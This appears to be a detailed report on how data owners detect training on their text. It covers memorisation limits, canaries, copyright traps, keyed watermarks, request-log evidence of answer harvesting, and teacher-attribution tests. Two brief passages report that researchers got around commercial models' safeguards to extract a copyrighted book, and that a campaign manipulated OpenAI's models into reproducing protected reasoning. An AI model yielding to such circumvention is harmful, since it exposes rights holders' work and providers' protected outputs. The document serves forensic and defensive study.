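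That is a good defence of extraction as evidence of memorisation, but the near-duplicate may have come from somebody other than the owner. Microsoft's Phi 4, which did not train on whole copyrighted books, could still reproduce four short stretches of Ta-Nehisi Coates's *We Were Eight Years in Power*, including a passage from the King James Bible and part of a speech by Barack Obama. An owner should therefore test passages that nobody else has quoted.

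### How much models reproduce

In 2025, Cooper and colleagues studied 200 books from Books3 and 14 models with public weights. They moved through each book ten characters at a time, so they tested nearly every part of it. For two books, the table gives the share of the text that lay within continuations the model would generate with a probability of at least 1%. All three models in the table were trained on Books3.

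| Model | *Harry Potter and the Sorcerer's Stone* | *Sandman Slim* |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B | 90.89% | 0.38% |
| Llama 1 65B | 25.48% | 0.27% |
| Pythia 12B | 0.40% | 0.34% |

Llama 3.1 70B had memorised little of most of the 200 books, including *Sandman Slim* by Richard Kadrey, one of the writers who sued Meta. Across random passages from Books3, it had memorised only about 0.6%. Yet the researchers regenerated nearly all of the *Harry Potter* book from the same model, starting with the first few words, so a low average rate is a poor guide to how much of a particular work a model has memorised.

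Commercial models' safeguards against reproducing books don't always work. In *Extracting books from production language models*, Ahmed, Cooper and colleagues (2026) recovered 95.8% of the same *Harry Potter* book from Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 76.8% from Gemini 2.5 Pro, 70.3% from Grok 3 and 4.0% from GPT-4.1. Gemini and Grok complied with requests to continue the text, while the researchers had to get around safeguards in the other two. GPT-4.1 refused to continue after the first chapter, so its low figure may reflect its refusals more than what it had memorised. The researchers used different settings for each model, and most of their attempts on eleven in-copyright books recovered 10% or less.

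A model can also have memorised text that practically never appears in its answers. In their 2026 paper on first principles, Cooper and colleagues set a separate memorisation threshold for each book, based on the highest probability that Llama 3.1 70B gave to any passage in a newer book by the same author, after removing quotations from older works. By this standard, the model had memorised 68.5% of *The Da Vinci Code*, but only 12.3% of the book would be likely to come out word for word within 100,000 attempts. Some thresholds were as low as 10⁻²⁷, and even a passage with a probability of 10⁻²¹ would take about 3 × 10²¹ attempts to produce. A tester with the model's weights can find such passages, but a customer of a commercial service can't.

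### Why most text leaves nothing to recover

A model's weights can store only a small part of its training data. In *How much do language models memorize?*, Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025) measured the limit by training small models on random strings. Random strings contain no grammar or facts to learn, so a model can predict them better than chance only by storing them. The amount stored levelled off at about 3.6 bits per parameter.

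The figure depends on the set-up. *How Large Must a Model Be to Grok?* (2026) got about 0.8 bits per parameter from a similar experiment, and *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) cites an estimate of 2 bits for made-up facts. Even at 3.6 bits per parameter, a model with 70 billion parameters could store only 252 billion bits. At a loss of 1.93, an average token takes about 2.8 bits to store, so if the model stored nothing else, it could hold about 90 billion tokens, or 0.6% of a 15-trillion-token training set.

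Repetition strongly affects which texts a model retains. Wei, Godbole and colleagues (2025), in *Hubble*, inserted texts up to 256 times into the training data of models with 1 or 8 billion parameters. Retention depended on how often a text appeared relative to the size of the whole dataset, so a password that appeared once in 100 billion tokens was easier to recover than one that appeared once in 500 billion. Models could also forget texts that appeared only early in training. Bordt and Pawelczyk found similar forgetting with benchmark questions. Questions repeated four times raised the final score by about one percentage point, while those repeated 144 times raised it by 19.

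Duplication probably explains much of the difference between *Harry Potter* and *Sandman Slim*, since the web is full of copies and quotations of *Harry Potter*. It has none of a confidential report stolen from a server. Morris and colleagues found that when they removed all duplicates from a large enough dataset, their small models completed training texts no more often than unseen ones.

Larger models generally memorise more, but size isn't the only factor. Llama 1 65B is nearly as large as Llama 3.1 70B and was also trained on Books3, yet it reproduced far less of *Harry Potter*. Memorisation also depends on how distinctive the text is. Bordt and Pawelczyk found that strings of rare tokens were the easiest to memorise. A very unusual sequence can sometimes be recovered after appearing only once in the training data, though an owner can't rely on that happening.

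Failure to extract a text is therefore weak evidence that the developer didn't use it. By the Wikipedia figures, one failed 50-token test lowers the probability that the developer trained on the text from 50% to only 49.8%. Pythia 12B trained on the whole *Harry Potter* book, but almost no extraction test would detect this. A test may also fail because its prompts are too short. Cooper and colleagues could extract about 12.5% of Toni Morrison's *Beloved* from Llama 3.1 70B with 50-token prompts, and nearly 80% with 800-token prompts.

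### Errors, names and formatting

A model that doesn't reproduce whole passages may still repeat mistakes. Suppose a stolen set of expert answers contains 20 wrong answers, and the suspect model gives the same wrong answer to eight of those questions. If models that never trained on the set would give each wrong answer 10% of the time, independently, the chance of eight or more matches is about one in 2,400. The true chance could be higher, because people and models tend to make the same mistakes, and a model that makes one is more likely to make a related one. The owner should measure the 10% rate on several unrelated models and leave out errors that any of them often make. An arbitrary slip, such as a wrong page number, is better evidence than a common misconception.

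Rare identifiers can greatly lower the false positive rate. A product code or project name that appears nowhere in public is almost impossible to guess, whereas a common name provides no evidence. The owner has to search public sources to check that the identifier isn't there, and that search can miss a page that the developer's crawler copied years ago.

Formatting habits are much weaker evidence about any one text. Mansour and Heckel (2024), in *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training*, trained classifiers to tell which public dataset a text came from. The datasets all came from Common Crawl, but their makers had extracted and filtered the pages differently. One dataset, DCLM, has unusually frequent line breaks between sentences. A classifier choosing between C4 and FineWeb was right 88% of the time, compared with 63% for two machine-learning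 researchers. A classifier choosing among three datasets was right 74.8% of the time, compared with 33.3% for guessing.

The differences partly survived rewriting. When another model rephrased the texts from C4 and FineWeb, classification accuracy fell to between 66.0% and 83.2%, depending on how freely it rewrote them. The differences also carried over into the output of models trained on these datasets. A classifier trained on the original datasets could tell from a model's generated text which one the model had trained on.

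This could help a developer whose own filtered dataset was stolen. The underlying web pages are public, so reproducing them doesn't prove theft, but the selection and formatting are the developer's own. An accuracy of 88% implies a false positive rate of roughly 12% for a single text, which is far too high for an accusation. Pooling hundreds of generated texts would reduce the random error, but it would not help if the suspect had lawfully built a similar dataset with the same public tools, because the classifier can only choose among the datasets it was trained to recognise. There may also be too few suitable models known not to have trained on the dataset to show that the false positive rate is even as low as 1%.

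### A stolen private code library

*Trained Without My Consent* (2024) describes a test for whether a model was trained on a given project's code, such as internal code that hackers stole from a company. The test compares the function, variable and class names in the project with those the model produces when completing the project's files. Apart from common words such as "get" and "set", these names tend to be particular to one project, as "settle_moorhen_backlog" would be.

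The company could give the model the beginning of a file and see whether it supplies names that the prompt doesn't contain. If each of the three words in a name had 1,000 plausible alternatives, there would be a billion possible names, and the chance of a lucky match in 1,000 prompts would be about one in a million. If one of the words, "moorhen", is the project's codename and appears in the prompt, only a million possibilities remain and the chance rises to one in 1,000. The company could also run the test on functions that it wrote after the theft. If the model produces those names too, such names are easier to guess than this estimate assumes.

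Such a library is fairly likely to be recognizable in a model's output. The name of a function called in 300 places appears 300 times even if the developer trains on the library only once, so the model is more likely to reproduce the names than the code around them. *Are AI Coders Snitches?* (2025) points out that existing definitions of membership assume that code appears exactly as it did in training. Odd names would still be recognizable if a developer changed the spacing and comments, but not if the developer renamed everything.

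The names could also have reached the model through an error message that an employee posted on a public forum. Testing a commercial service means sending pieces of private code to the company under suspicion. The owner can limit the exposure by using short prompts and removing passwords and access keys. If the weights are public, the owner can run the whole test on its own computers.

### A table of ten million personal records

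Suppose the stolen data is a table of ten million customers, with names, birth dates, addresses and account numbers. If each record contains about 100 bits of unpredictable information, the table contains a billion bits, only 0.4% of the 70-billion-parameter model's estimated capacity. But the model won't necessarily store the records just because it has room for them. *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* cites an estimate that a model would need about a trillion parameters and 100 passes through the data to memorise all the facts in Wikidata, a public database. A developer would probably train on the customer table only once, if its filters for personal data didn't remove the table first. Most of the records would then be unrecoverable.

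Any stolen record that the model did reproduce would be excellent evidence that it was trained on the stolen data. Suppose the company assigned nine-digit account numbers at random, and a tester gives the model 10,000 customers' names and birth dates and asks once for each account number. If the model had never seen the records, its chance of guessing even one number correctly would be about one in 100,000. Addresses and telephone numbers would be much less useful, because the model could have learned them from public pages or another breach.

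The surviving records are hard to find. If the model had retained one in 100,000, a sample of 10,000 customers would include a retained record only about 10% of the time. Testing all ten million would yield about 100 correct numbers, against 0.01 expected by chance. On a commercial service, though, that would mean sending every customer's name and birth date to the suspected developer, and each success would reveal a private account number to the tester. Wei and colleagues largely avoided this problem by inserting biographies generated from templates, but a company testing for real stolen records can't. It would be safest for an independent examiner to run the model on an isolated computer and report only the number of matches, which requires either public weights or the developer's cooperation.

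## Canaries and data watermarks planted before a theft

The account numbers in the last example would be strong evidence because the company assigned them at random. An owner can create similar evidence for other data by planting a random mark in it before a theft. A canary is a single random text, such as a meaningless string of characters, while a data watermark is a faint statistical pattern that runs through a whole dataset.

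### Why a random mark gives a valid test

Suppose a company generates 1,000 random strings of the same length, picks one at random to put in its files, and keeps the other 999 in a safe. When the company later gets access to a suspect model, it computes the model's loss on all 1,000 strings. The p-value is 0.001 if the planted string has the lowest loss, and 0.01 if it has the tenth lowest.

This test has the valid baseline that ordinary membership tests lack, as Zhang and colleagues prove. Take any model that trained without the planted string. At most *k* strings can rank among its *k* lowest losses, and the company was equally likely to draw any string on the list. So

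false positive rate ≤ *k* / number of strings

The company doesn't need to know anything about the developer's other data or methods. The model might have an unusually low loss on one of the strings without having trained on it, but the company had only a 1 in 1,000 chance of drawing that string.

The proof depends on two conditions. First, the company has to draw the string at random, without looking at the model. If it chose the string after seeing the model's losses, it could make any developer look guilty, so it should file a record of the draw with a third party in advance. Second, the planted string must not influence anything else the developer might train on. Harry Potter's name would fail this condition even if J. K. Rowling had chosen it at random, because other texts repeat it. Zhang and colleagues suggest marks that nobody has a reason to repeat, such as a random nine-digit number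 on each news article or a string hidden in a web page's code.

Researchers often convert the rank into a number called exposure, for which Jagielski gives this formula:

exposure = log₂(number of unused strings) − log₂(rank of the planted string)

When a canary is ranked against about 1,000 unused strings, ranking first gives an exposure of about 10 and ranking in the middle gives 1. Jagielski advises anyone who plants several canaries to compare their exposures with the results of random guessing, which have a median of about 1 and a mean of about 1.44.

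Several canaries can together provide good evidence even if none ranks near the top of its list. If a company plants 20 canaries, each drawn from its own list, and 16 rank in the better half of their lists, the p-value is about 0.006.

### Invented streets, test strings and copyright traps

Mapmakers have added invented streets and towns to their maps to catch copyists, and dictionary publishers have added invented names, as Meeus, Shilov and colleagues recount in *Copyright Traps for Large Language Models* (2024). If an invented street appears in a competitor's map, the copying is obvious. A language model rarely reproduces its training data that plainly, so the owner usually has to measure how the planted data affects the model's predictions.

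BIG-bench, a public collection of test questions for language models, has a long random identifier in its files. Developers can search their training data for it and remove the files, and outsiders can check whether a model can reproduce it. The identifier is too long to guess, but people have copied it into other web pages, so a model that can reproduce it may never have trained on the test questions.

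A chatbot that searches the web can also repeat a canary it has just read. In October 2025 Reddit sued Perplexity, which runs an AI search service, along with several scraping companies. Reddit said it had created a test post that only Google's search engine could crawl, and that the post's contents appeared in Perplexity's answers within hours. If so, this is good evidence that Perplexity got Reddit's text through Google's search results, but it isn't evidence of training, because a search service can quote a page without changing the model's weights. An invented street in a chatbot's answer could likewise come from either search or training. To test for training, the data's owner has to switch off the search function or run the model's weights separately.

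Copyright traps are strings that an author adds to a book to make training on it detectable. Meeus and colleagues worked with the team training the 1.3-billion-parameter model CroissantLLM on 3 trillion tokens. They first confirmed that existing tests could barely identify which ordinary books the model had trained on. They also put random strings of 25, 50 or 100 tokens into thousands of other public-domain books, repeating them up to 1,000 times in each.

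Strings that appeared 100 times in a book were undetectable. For strings of 100 tokens that appeared 1,000 times, the AUC for detecting them was 0.748. It rose from about 0.65 for the most predictable strings to about 0.8 for the most surprising.

This takes a lot of repetition. A thousand copies of a 100-token string contain 100,000 tokens, about as many as the average book in the experiment, and the model trained on all the text twice. An author could hide the copies on a web page, but readers of an ordinary book would notice that half of it was gibberish.

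An AUC of 0.748 is also too low to prove that a model trained on one particular book. A publisher with many trapped books could pool the results, as in dataset inference. If the scores follow bell curves of equal width, the planted strings score on average 0.94 standard deviations better than unused ones, so 20 books would give a z-score of 4.2, or a p-value of about 0.00001. The publisher can generate as many unused strings as it needs for comparison, but a breach victim rarely has enough held-out documents.

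Repetition has another disadvantage, which is that developers routinely delete duplicate passages. Shilov, Meeus and de Montjoye (2024), in *Mosaic Memory*, therefore tried copies that differed slightly from one another. They fine-tuned CroissantLLM on 100 books, each with ten copies of its own 100-token string:

| Copies in each book | AUC |
|---|---|
| One | 0.59 |
| Ten, identical | 0.90 |
| Ten, with 4 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.87 |
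| Ten, with 32 tokens replaced in each variant | 0.68 |

The model evidently learned from the parts that the copies shared. Many deduplication programs remove only exact repeats of 50 tokens or more, and four evenly spaced replacements typically prevented removal. Ten copies were enough here because the books were the only data in a short fine-tuning run, so the result doesn't show that ten would be enough in pretraining.

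Data owners could also plant plausible invented facts, which a tester could ask a chatbot about directly. Huang, Chaudhuri and Wang (2026) object in *Dataset Watermarking with Provable Black-Box Detection* that invented facts distort the meaning of a dataset and that random strings make it less readable. An invented fact could also violate the second condition of the rank test if people believed it and repeated it elsewhere.

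### How a keyed watermark works

A watermark avoids adding foreign text by changing how the owner's own text is worded. The version that Kirchenbauer and colleagues tested works as follows:

1. The owner picks a secret key, which is a random number.
2. For every pair of tokens that might come before a word, a formula uses the key to divide the vocabulary into a favoured half and a disfavoured half. The division looks random to anyone without the key, and changes with each pair.
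3. A language model paraphrases the owner's documents. At each step, the software raises the odds of the favoured tokens. In these experiments it multiplied them by about 55, so if two words fit equally well and only one is favoured, the model picks that one 98% of the time.
4. The owner distributes only the paraphrased documents.
5. A developer trains a model on them, and the model learns a slight preference for the favoured tokens.
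6. The owner runs the suspect model over the marked documents and counts how often its most probable next token is a favoured one. To avoid counting the same habit many times, the owner counts each pair of preceding tokens only once.

Tom Sander and colleagues demonstrated the fifth step in 2024 and called the inherited preference "radioactivity". According to Zhang and colleagues, it can be detected with high confidence even if only 5% of the training text is watermarked. They regard the key as a random canary spread through the text, because the owner drew it from a huge number of equally good keys.

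A model that never trained on the watermark should choose favoured tokens about half the time. If it does so *x* times out of *n*, the z-score is

z = (*x* − *n*/2) / √(*n*/4)

Suppose the suspect model chooses favoured tokens in 5,150 of 10,000 positions, or 51.5%. The expected count by chance is 5,000, with a standard deviation of 50, so the z-score is 3 and the p-value is about 0.001. The same rate over 1,000 positions would give a z-score of only 0.9.

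The formula assumes the positions are independent. If the 10,000 positions carried only as much information as 2,500 independent ones, the correct z-score would be 1.5, which is weak evidence. Kirchenbauer and colleagues avoid this problem by applying the rank test to keys instead of strings, ranking the owner's key among unused ones. They used a million keys, so the smallest possible p-value was one in a million.

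### Tests at low and high exposure

In their fine-tuning experiment, Kirchenbauer and colleagues trained Qwen3-1.7B on 1,500 documents about invented events. They divided the documents into 2 to 16 groups and marked each group with its own key. They then mixed the documents into fine-tuning runs of 131 million tokens, repeating them 1 to 16 times. Text marked with any one key made up 0.05% to 6.3% of a run. For every model trained on marked documents, they trained a matching model on the unmarked originals, so that the test had to detect the watermark rather than the subject matter.

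These are the AUCs with 16 groups, the setting with the smallest shares and the most trials:

| Passes over the documents | Share of training tokens per key | Watermark, documents tested separately | Watermark, documents joined as in training | Plain loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05% | 0.57 | 0.71 | 0.98 |
| 2 | 0.11% | 0.65 | 0.89 | 1.00 |
| 4 | 0.21% | 0.84 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
| 8 | 0.42% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
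| 16 | 0.80% | 1.00 | 1.00 | 1.00 |

Testing the documents separately is more realistic, because an owner wouldn't know how the developer had joined them into long training sequences. Tested this way, the watermark was barely more detectable than by guessing after one training pass, but detection was essentially perfect after eight. At four passes the AUC was 0.84, but the typical p-value was about 0.07, which is fairly weak evidence.

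Repetition appears to matter more for detection than a key's share of the training tokens. With four groups and two passes, a key made up 0.44% of the tokens, slightly more than with 16 groups and eight passes. The AUC was 0.72 with four groups and 1.00 with 16, but the four-group figure comes from far fewer trials.

Plain loss did better than the watermark at low exposure, even without reference models. But an owner using loss would need held-out texts to decide how low a loss is suspicious, whereas the watermark test gives a p-value without them.

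Kirchenbauer and colleagues also tried runs of about 10 billion tokens, in which one key's text made up between 0.005% and 0.077% of the total. Some runs continued training the finished Qwen3 model, and others trained a new model of the same design from scratch. The table gives the typical p-values, with a range where these varied with the timing of the marked text:

| Passes over the marked documents | Continued from Qwen3 | Trained from scratch |
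|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.05 to 0.14 | 0.15 to 0.40 |
| 4 | 0.02 to 0.05 | 0.03 to 0.11 |
| 8 | 0.02 | 0.0001 to 0.0005 |
| 16 | 0.0002 to 0.007 | 0.000001 |

After one pass, the test couldn't distinguish marked models from unmarked ones. After 16 passes, it gave its lowest possible p-value for the models trained from scratch. Each setting had only two marked and two unmarked models, so the results are rough. The loss-based tests again worked almost perfectly in nearly every setting.

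The p-values for the continued runs are also less convincing than they look, because one of the two keys scored high even on models that had never trained on it. This is consistent with the rank test, which guarantees only that one in 100 randomly drawn keys will reach the top 1% by chance. But an owner who has drawn such a key has to keep using it. If the key happens to score high on Qwen3, the test could give a false positive for every company that builds on Qwen3, and the repeated positives would look like mounting evidence.

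Kirchenbauer and colleagues suggest that owners test keys on existing models and keep only those that score normally. The owner would then have to compare the chosen key only with others that passed the same test, because otherwise it would no longer be a random draw from the keys being compared.

### Three other watermarks

*Perturb Your Data* (Shetty, Haque and colleagues, 2026) describes SPECTRA, which watermarks documents by paraphrasing them, without a secret key. A language model writes ten paraphrases of each document. A separate scoring model, which hasn't trained on the documents, measures how predictable each paraphrase is, and the owner publishes one that scores close to the original. Later, the owner checks whether the published paraphrases are more predictable to the suspect model, relative to the private originals, than they are to the scoring model, which would suggest that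 the suspect model trained on them.

Shetty and colleagues further trained a 410-million-parameter model on 5 billion tokens, including four marked collections. Each collection made up between 0.001% and 0.003% of the total, by their token counts. They detected all four, with p-values between 10⁻⁶⁰ and 10⁻¹². They note that an earlier test of favoured-word watermarks by Sander's team needed at least 16 repetitions.

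SPECTRA is probably so sensitive because it is a loss-based test that uses the private originals as comparison texts. It shares the weakness of such tests, which is that two models can score paraphrases differently for reasons unrelated to training. Shetty and colleagues report nine checks on models that hadn't trained on the marked text. None gave a p-value below their strict threshold of 0.0001, but six gave one below 0.05, which a sound test would do in only about one check in 20. A p-value of 10⁻¹² from this test therefore can't be interpreted in the usual way.

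*Leave No Trace* (Zhang, Chen and colleagues, 2025) presents TRACE, which uses only a model's written answers to test whether it was trained on a particular dataset. The method first paraphrases the dataset with SynthID, Google DeepMind's watermark. The paraphrasing model generates several candidates for each token, and a secret key determines which one is used. Averaged over all possible keys, the probability of each word stays the same, so the method should not favour any particular style. The tester then puts the dataset's questions to the suspect model and scores only the tokens where another model has no clear prediction of what comes next. The watermark has little influence where only one word fits, so the other tokens mostly add noise.

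The team fine-tuned models with 3 to 7 billion parameters, each only on the marked dataset. Across 12 combinations of model and dataset, the p-values ranged from 0.05 down to 10⁻¹⁷². When the team trained one model further on 2.94 million unmarked examples, its p-value rose from 10⁻⁹⁴ to 10⁻³⁶. Twelve checks on models that had not been trained on marked data gave no p-value below 0.10, which is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 22%. Six of those 12 p-values were 0.98 or higher, far more than expected by chance. Some keys may have scored unusually low on these models, and if so, others could score unusually high.

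Huang and colleagues mark a dataset by changing which words occur together. They choose 250 random pairs from the dataset's fairly common words and have GPT-5 edit the text so that the words in each pair appear in the same example more often. For example, GPT-5 added the words "people" and "planet" to a question about protecting animal habitats. To test a model, they ask it 20,000 times to make up a quiz question, then check whether the secret pairs occur together unusually often in its responses.

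Suppose 2% of all possible pairs pass the threshold for occurring together unusually often. About five of the 250 secret pairs should then pass by chance, and if 12 do, the p-value is about 0.005. As in the rank test, the unused pairs provide the baseline. Huang and colleagues prove that the false positive rate can't exceed the stated level for any model, even if its answers depend on one another. When they tested 1,000 random keys on unmarked models, the rate almost always stayed at or below that level.

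Researchers fine-tuned four models with 2 to 9 billion parameters on 1,000 watermarked exam questions at a time. Their method detected the watermark in 58 of 60 runs at the 0.05 level, compared with 36 for TRACE and 10 for a favoured-word watermark tested on written answers alone. The comparison may be somewhat unfair to TRACE, which works less well when a model's answers are short and predictable, as answers to exam questions tend to be.

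They also checked STAMP, which compares a model's predictions on a published paraphrase with those on several private ones. On one set of questions, it flagged unmarked models 15.8% of the time, when the rate should have been 5%. The published paraphrase can happen to be easier to predict than the private ones.

| Method | What the tester needs | Largest test | False positives |
|---|---|---|---|
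| Favoured words | Next-token predictions | 1.7 billion parameters, 10 billion tokens; 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Correct on average over keys, but one key can run high |
| SPECTRA | Token probabilities | 410 million parameters, 5 billion tokens | None in nine checks at 0.0001, six at 0.05 |
| TRACE | Written answers | 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning | None in 12 checks at 0.05 |
| Word pairs | Written answers | 9 billion parameters, fine-tuning | Proven limit, supported by 1,000 trial keys |

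Of the four, the word-pair method is best suited to accusing the developer of a closed commercial model, because it works with ordinary answers and has a guaranteed false positive rate. Nobody has published a test of it in pretraining, or tested any of the four methods in published work on a model close in size to the leading ones.

### Marking data that hackers might steal

Researchers designed these methods mainly for owners who publish a marked version and keep the original private. Hackers who break into a company's server may take the unmarked original. The mark is useful after a breach only if it is in employees' everyday working copies and the originals are kept offline. Marking data now does not help owners whose data has already been stolen.

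A company could give each office or customer a copy of its data with a different key. When *Leave No Trace* fine-tuned a model on two datasets with different keys, each key gave a strong signal on questions from its own dataset and none on questions from the other. Keys might therefore help show which copy a developer had used. Using them on several versions of one dataset is harder, since each copy needs another round of paraphrasing and checking.

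A company can't mark some data by rewording it, because a drug dose, an account number, a sensor reading or a line of working code has to stay exactly as it is. It could instead add fake records, such as made-up customers with random account numbers. But a model that trains once on a table of ten million customers will probably retain almost none of them, real or fake, and the company's staff would have to avoid billing the fake ones. In source code, the comments are easier to mark than the instructions.

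Paraphrasing can also introduce errors. Huang and colleagues used another AI model to check whether marked exam questions still had the same correct answer. By this check, 96% of the questions from one benchmark did after the word-pair edits, 84% after paraphrasing with SynthID and 82% after paraphrasing with favoured words. The paraphrasing model was also weaker in the last two cases, which may account for part of the difference. Even at 96%, a supplier with 72,000 expert answers might damage nearly 3,000 of them, unless experts checked the edits. Paraphrasing can also add false or unsupported claims, which would be a problem in medical notes. In an example that Shetty and colleagues print, it changed a statement that a rugby player captained a hockey club in its first season into a statement that he led it to success.

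Developers can also weaken a mark unknowingly when they remove duplicates and text that looks like gibberish, or when they have models rewrite their training data, as some do. Huang and colleagues found that their watermark usually survived light editing, such as replacing a fifth of the words with synonyms, but they don't claim it would survive complete rewriting. A developer who suspected a watermark would have more reason to look for it, and Kirchenbauer and colleagues leave open whether a pattern can be both easy for a model to learn and undetectable without the key.

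The marked data also has to be a large enough share of what the model trains on. Suppose the 72,000 expert answers average 500 tokens, for a total of 36 million. That is 0.0001% of the 36 trillion tokens in Qwen3's training set. The smallest share in the 10-billion-token runs was fifty times as large, and even then a single pass left no detectable trace. The same answers would be 0.18% of the 20 billion tokens that Olmo 3 used for supervised fine-tuning. At about that share, Kirchenbauer and colleagues' test reached an AUC of 0.84 after four passes. When marked text made up 0.7% of the fine-tuning data, the word-pair method still detected its watermark in the two larger models, but no longer in the two smaller ones.

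## Detecting that a model was trained on another model's answers

If a rival harvests answers from a company's model, the company is better placed to detect training on them than a data breach victim would be. It can mark the answers before sending them, and it normally has a log of who requested them and when. It can also have the model generate new answers to the same questions for comparison, whereas few breach victims have a suitable held-out set.

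### Evidence in the request log

A single request for training data can look like any other, so providers search for patterns across many requests and accounts. Anthropic lists three typical signs: a huge volume of requests aimed at a few skills, highly repetitive prompts, and topics useful for training. It has built classifiers to detect such traffic, including attempts to draw out the model's reasoning. It has also built tools to find accounts acting together.

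Looking at accounts one at a time would raise too many false alarms. Suppose a service has ten million accounts, of which 24,000 are fraudulent, and a classifier catches 90% of those while wrongly flagging 1% of the rest. It would flag 21,600 fraudulent accounts and nearly 100,000 ordinary ones, so only 18% of its flags would be right. An investigator can narrow down the flagged accounts by checking which ones share a payment method, send variations of one prompt or become active at the same times. But a hundred employees of an honest company might also share a payment card and a prompt template, so these signs are better evidence that accounts are connected than of what their owner does with the answers.

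Anthropic relied heavily on metadata, the technical information that comes with a request, to identify the developer behind each group of accounts. It said that metadata linked one group to specific researchers at DeepSeek, and that the accounts in this group shared payment methods and sent synchronised traffic. For Moonshot, it said that metadata matched the public profiles of senior staff. For MiniMax, it cited metadata and evidence from network infrastructure, and found that the timing fitted the company's public product plans. Anthropic expressed high confidence in all three attributions, and said that other companies had in some cases seen the same actors on their own services.

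OpenAI said the people behind the campaign it disrupted had manipulated its models into reproducing protected reasoning, without breaking its encryption or entering a database. Johnson noted that OpenAI gave no hard evidence for linking part of the campaign to Moonshot.

According to the advisory by the NSA, CISA and FBI, the accused companies sent requests to American models through the developers' own services, cloud providers and resellers. Just Security reports that when Anthropic banned accounts, others replaced them within hours. Each provider may see only part of a campaign, so the agencies recommend that providers share what they find, according to eSecurity Planet.

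Anthropic didn't publish its raw logs, so outsiders can't check how closely the metadata matched or how many accounts Anthropic grouped by mistake. Resellers make such mistakes more likely because they mix harvesting requests with those of unrelated customers. Outsiders also can't compare MiniMax's public product plans with the dates of the requests, because they don't have those dates.

Even a perfect log would be evidence only that a developer collected the answers. Evidence that the developer trained on them has to come from the student model or from inside the company.

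### A model that calls itself Claude

Some Chinese models have identified themselves as Claude, but this is weak evidence that their developers harvested Claude's answers. A model learns what to call itself from its training text, and the public web contains many conversations in which an assistant introduces itself as Claude or ChatGPT. The name could come from those pages, from a dataset that someone else collected, or from the answers of a third model that had already learned it. A model that gives its correct name may also have been trained on Claude's answers, because developers usually teach a model its own name before releasing it.

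Stock phrases have similar weaknesses. In *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026) counted them in 200 mathematics answers from each of several models. Meta's Llama 3.3 70B used numbered "Step" headings in every answer, while Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote "Let's solve this step by step" in 33% of its answers. Many human tutors write that too, and a custom prompt can stop a teacher model from using its usual format.

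### Comparing a model with its earlier version

Rawat and colleagues developed a more systematic test, which needs no planted mark. They have each candidate teacher answer a set of questions, then measure how much better the suspect model predicts those answers than an earlier version of the same model does:

score for a teacher = earlier version's loss on its answers − suspect's loss on its answers

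Suppose the earlier version of the suspect model has a loss of 1.20 on teacher A's answers and 0.90 on teacher B's, while the suspect has losses of 0.95 and 0.80. B's answers are more predictable, so both models have a lower loss on them. But the loss fell by 0.25 on A's answers and 0.10 on B's, so A is more likely to be the teacher. The tester can use new answers from the teachers instead of the ones the suspect trained on.

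To check the method, the team fine-tuned four small models, with 1.5 to 4 billion parameters, on answers that three teacher models gave to two sets of questions. They kept the 19 resulting students that had improved at mathematics and tested each on the question set it hadn't been trained on. The candidates were the three teachers and one other model.

| Method | Students traced to the right teacher, out of 19 |
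|---|---|
| Guessing | About 5 |
| Loss | 2 |
| Min-K% | 2 |
| Loss divided by compressed size | 7 |
| Fall in loss since the earlier version | 19 |

Plain loss did worse than guessing because it tends to favour whichever teacher is easiest to predict. Dividing the loss by compressed size identified the right teacher for all seven students of Llama 3.3 70B and the wrong one for the other 12, the same result as always naming Llama.

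Very little training is enough to leave this trace. When one small model was trained on each of the three teachers' answers, the method already ranked the right teacher first after 32 examples. It also picked DeepSeek-R1 out of ten candidates as the teacher of all seven public models whose developers had openly trained them on R1's answers.

Establishing that a model had a teacher at all is harder, because some candidate always ranks first, even if none was the teacher. Rawat and colleagues therefore require the leading candidate to beat the runner-up by more than a threshold on both question sets. They set the threshold using other students whose teachers they know. The test flagged 13 of the 19 students, including all 12 that had learned from reasoning models but only one of the seven that had learned from Llama.

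When the researchers removed the true teacher from the list, the test never identified another model as the teacher. With 19 trials, that result is compatible with a false positive rate as high as 15%. But when they set the threshold without using any of the teacher's students, the test identified the wrong model in five of the 19 cases. An investigator would have to set the threshold this way for a closed model with no known students. The trials also don't show how often the test would identify a teacher for a model that had none, because all 19 students had one.

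The tester also needs token probabilities from the suspect model and, as a reference, a suitable earlier version of it that wasn't trained on the same teacher's answers. For one Llama student, the method identified the wrong teacher when the reference was a version without instruction training. The method also assumes that the student had only one teacher and that the developer used its answers in the last stage of training.

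The test also needs the teacher's reasoning. With only R1's final answers, it identified the right teacher for none of the seven public models. Outsiders can't see the full reasoning of the leading American models, but the companies that own them can. OpenAI or Anthropic could therefore run a better version of the test on an open-weight Chinese model than an academic could.

Qin Shi and colleagues published an earlier method in 2025 for students with open weights. It also chooses from a list of possible teachers. Rawat and colleagues describe it as a method for image classifiers and image generators that tests them on artificially generated inputs. Rawat and colleagues apply the idea to language models, using the teachers' written answers instead of artificial inputs.

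### QwQ, DeepSeek-R1 and GPT-OSS

Rawat and colleagues also tried the method on three cases in which nobody outside the companies knows the answer. They describe the results as preliminary. One of the cases concerns DeepSeek. OpenAI, a competitor of DeepSeek, helped fund the work and employs one of the six researchers.

The clearest result is for QwQ-32B, a reasoning model that Alibaba released in March 2025. Compared with the November 2024 preview version, its loss fell much more on DeepSeek-R1's answers than on any other candidate model's. R1 came out between the two versions, which is consistent with QwQ-32B having been trained on its answers.

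For DeepSeek-R1 itself, the method ranked OpenAI's o1 and the QwQ preview near the top. The team also looked for o1's tendency to use unusual typographic characters more often than most models. They compared o1's original answers with versions that replaced those characters with plain-text codes, and measured how much further the suspect model's loss had fallen on the originals. The difference was 0.94 for R1, compared with 0.06 to 0.07 for four student models the team had trained on o1's answers and at most 0.04 for nine models that probably had not been trained on them.

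This result depends heavily on the choice of reference model. For GPT-OSS-120B, the difference was 0.32 with one reference model and 0.83 with another. R1's reference was an earlier DeepSeek model with 16 billion parameters, which may simply have been bad at predicting unusual characters. The result therefore adds some evidence to the account records that OpenAI and Microsoft described, but less than it first appears to.

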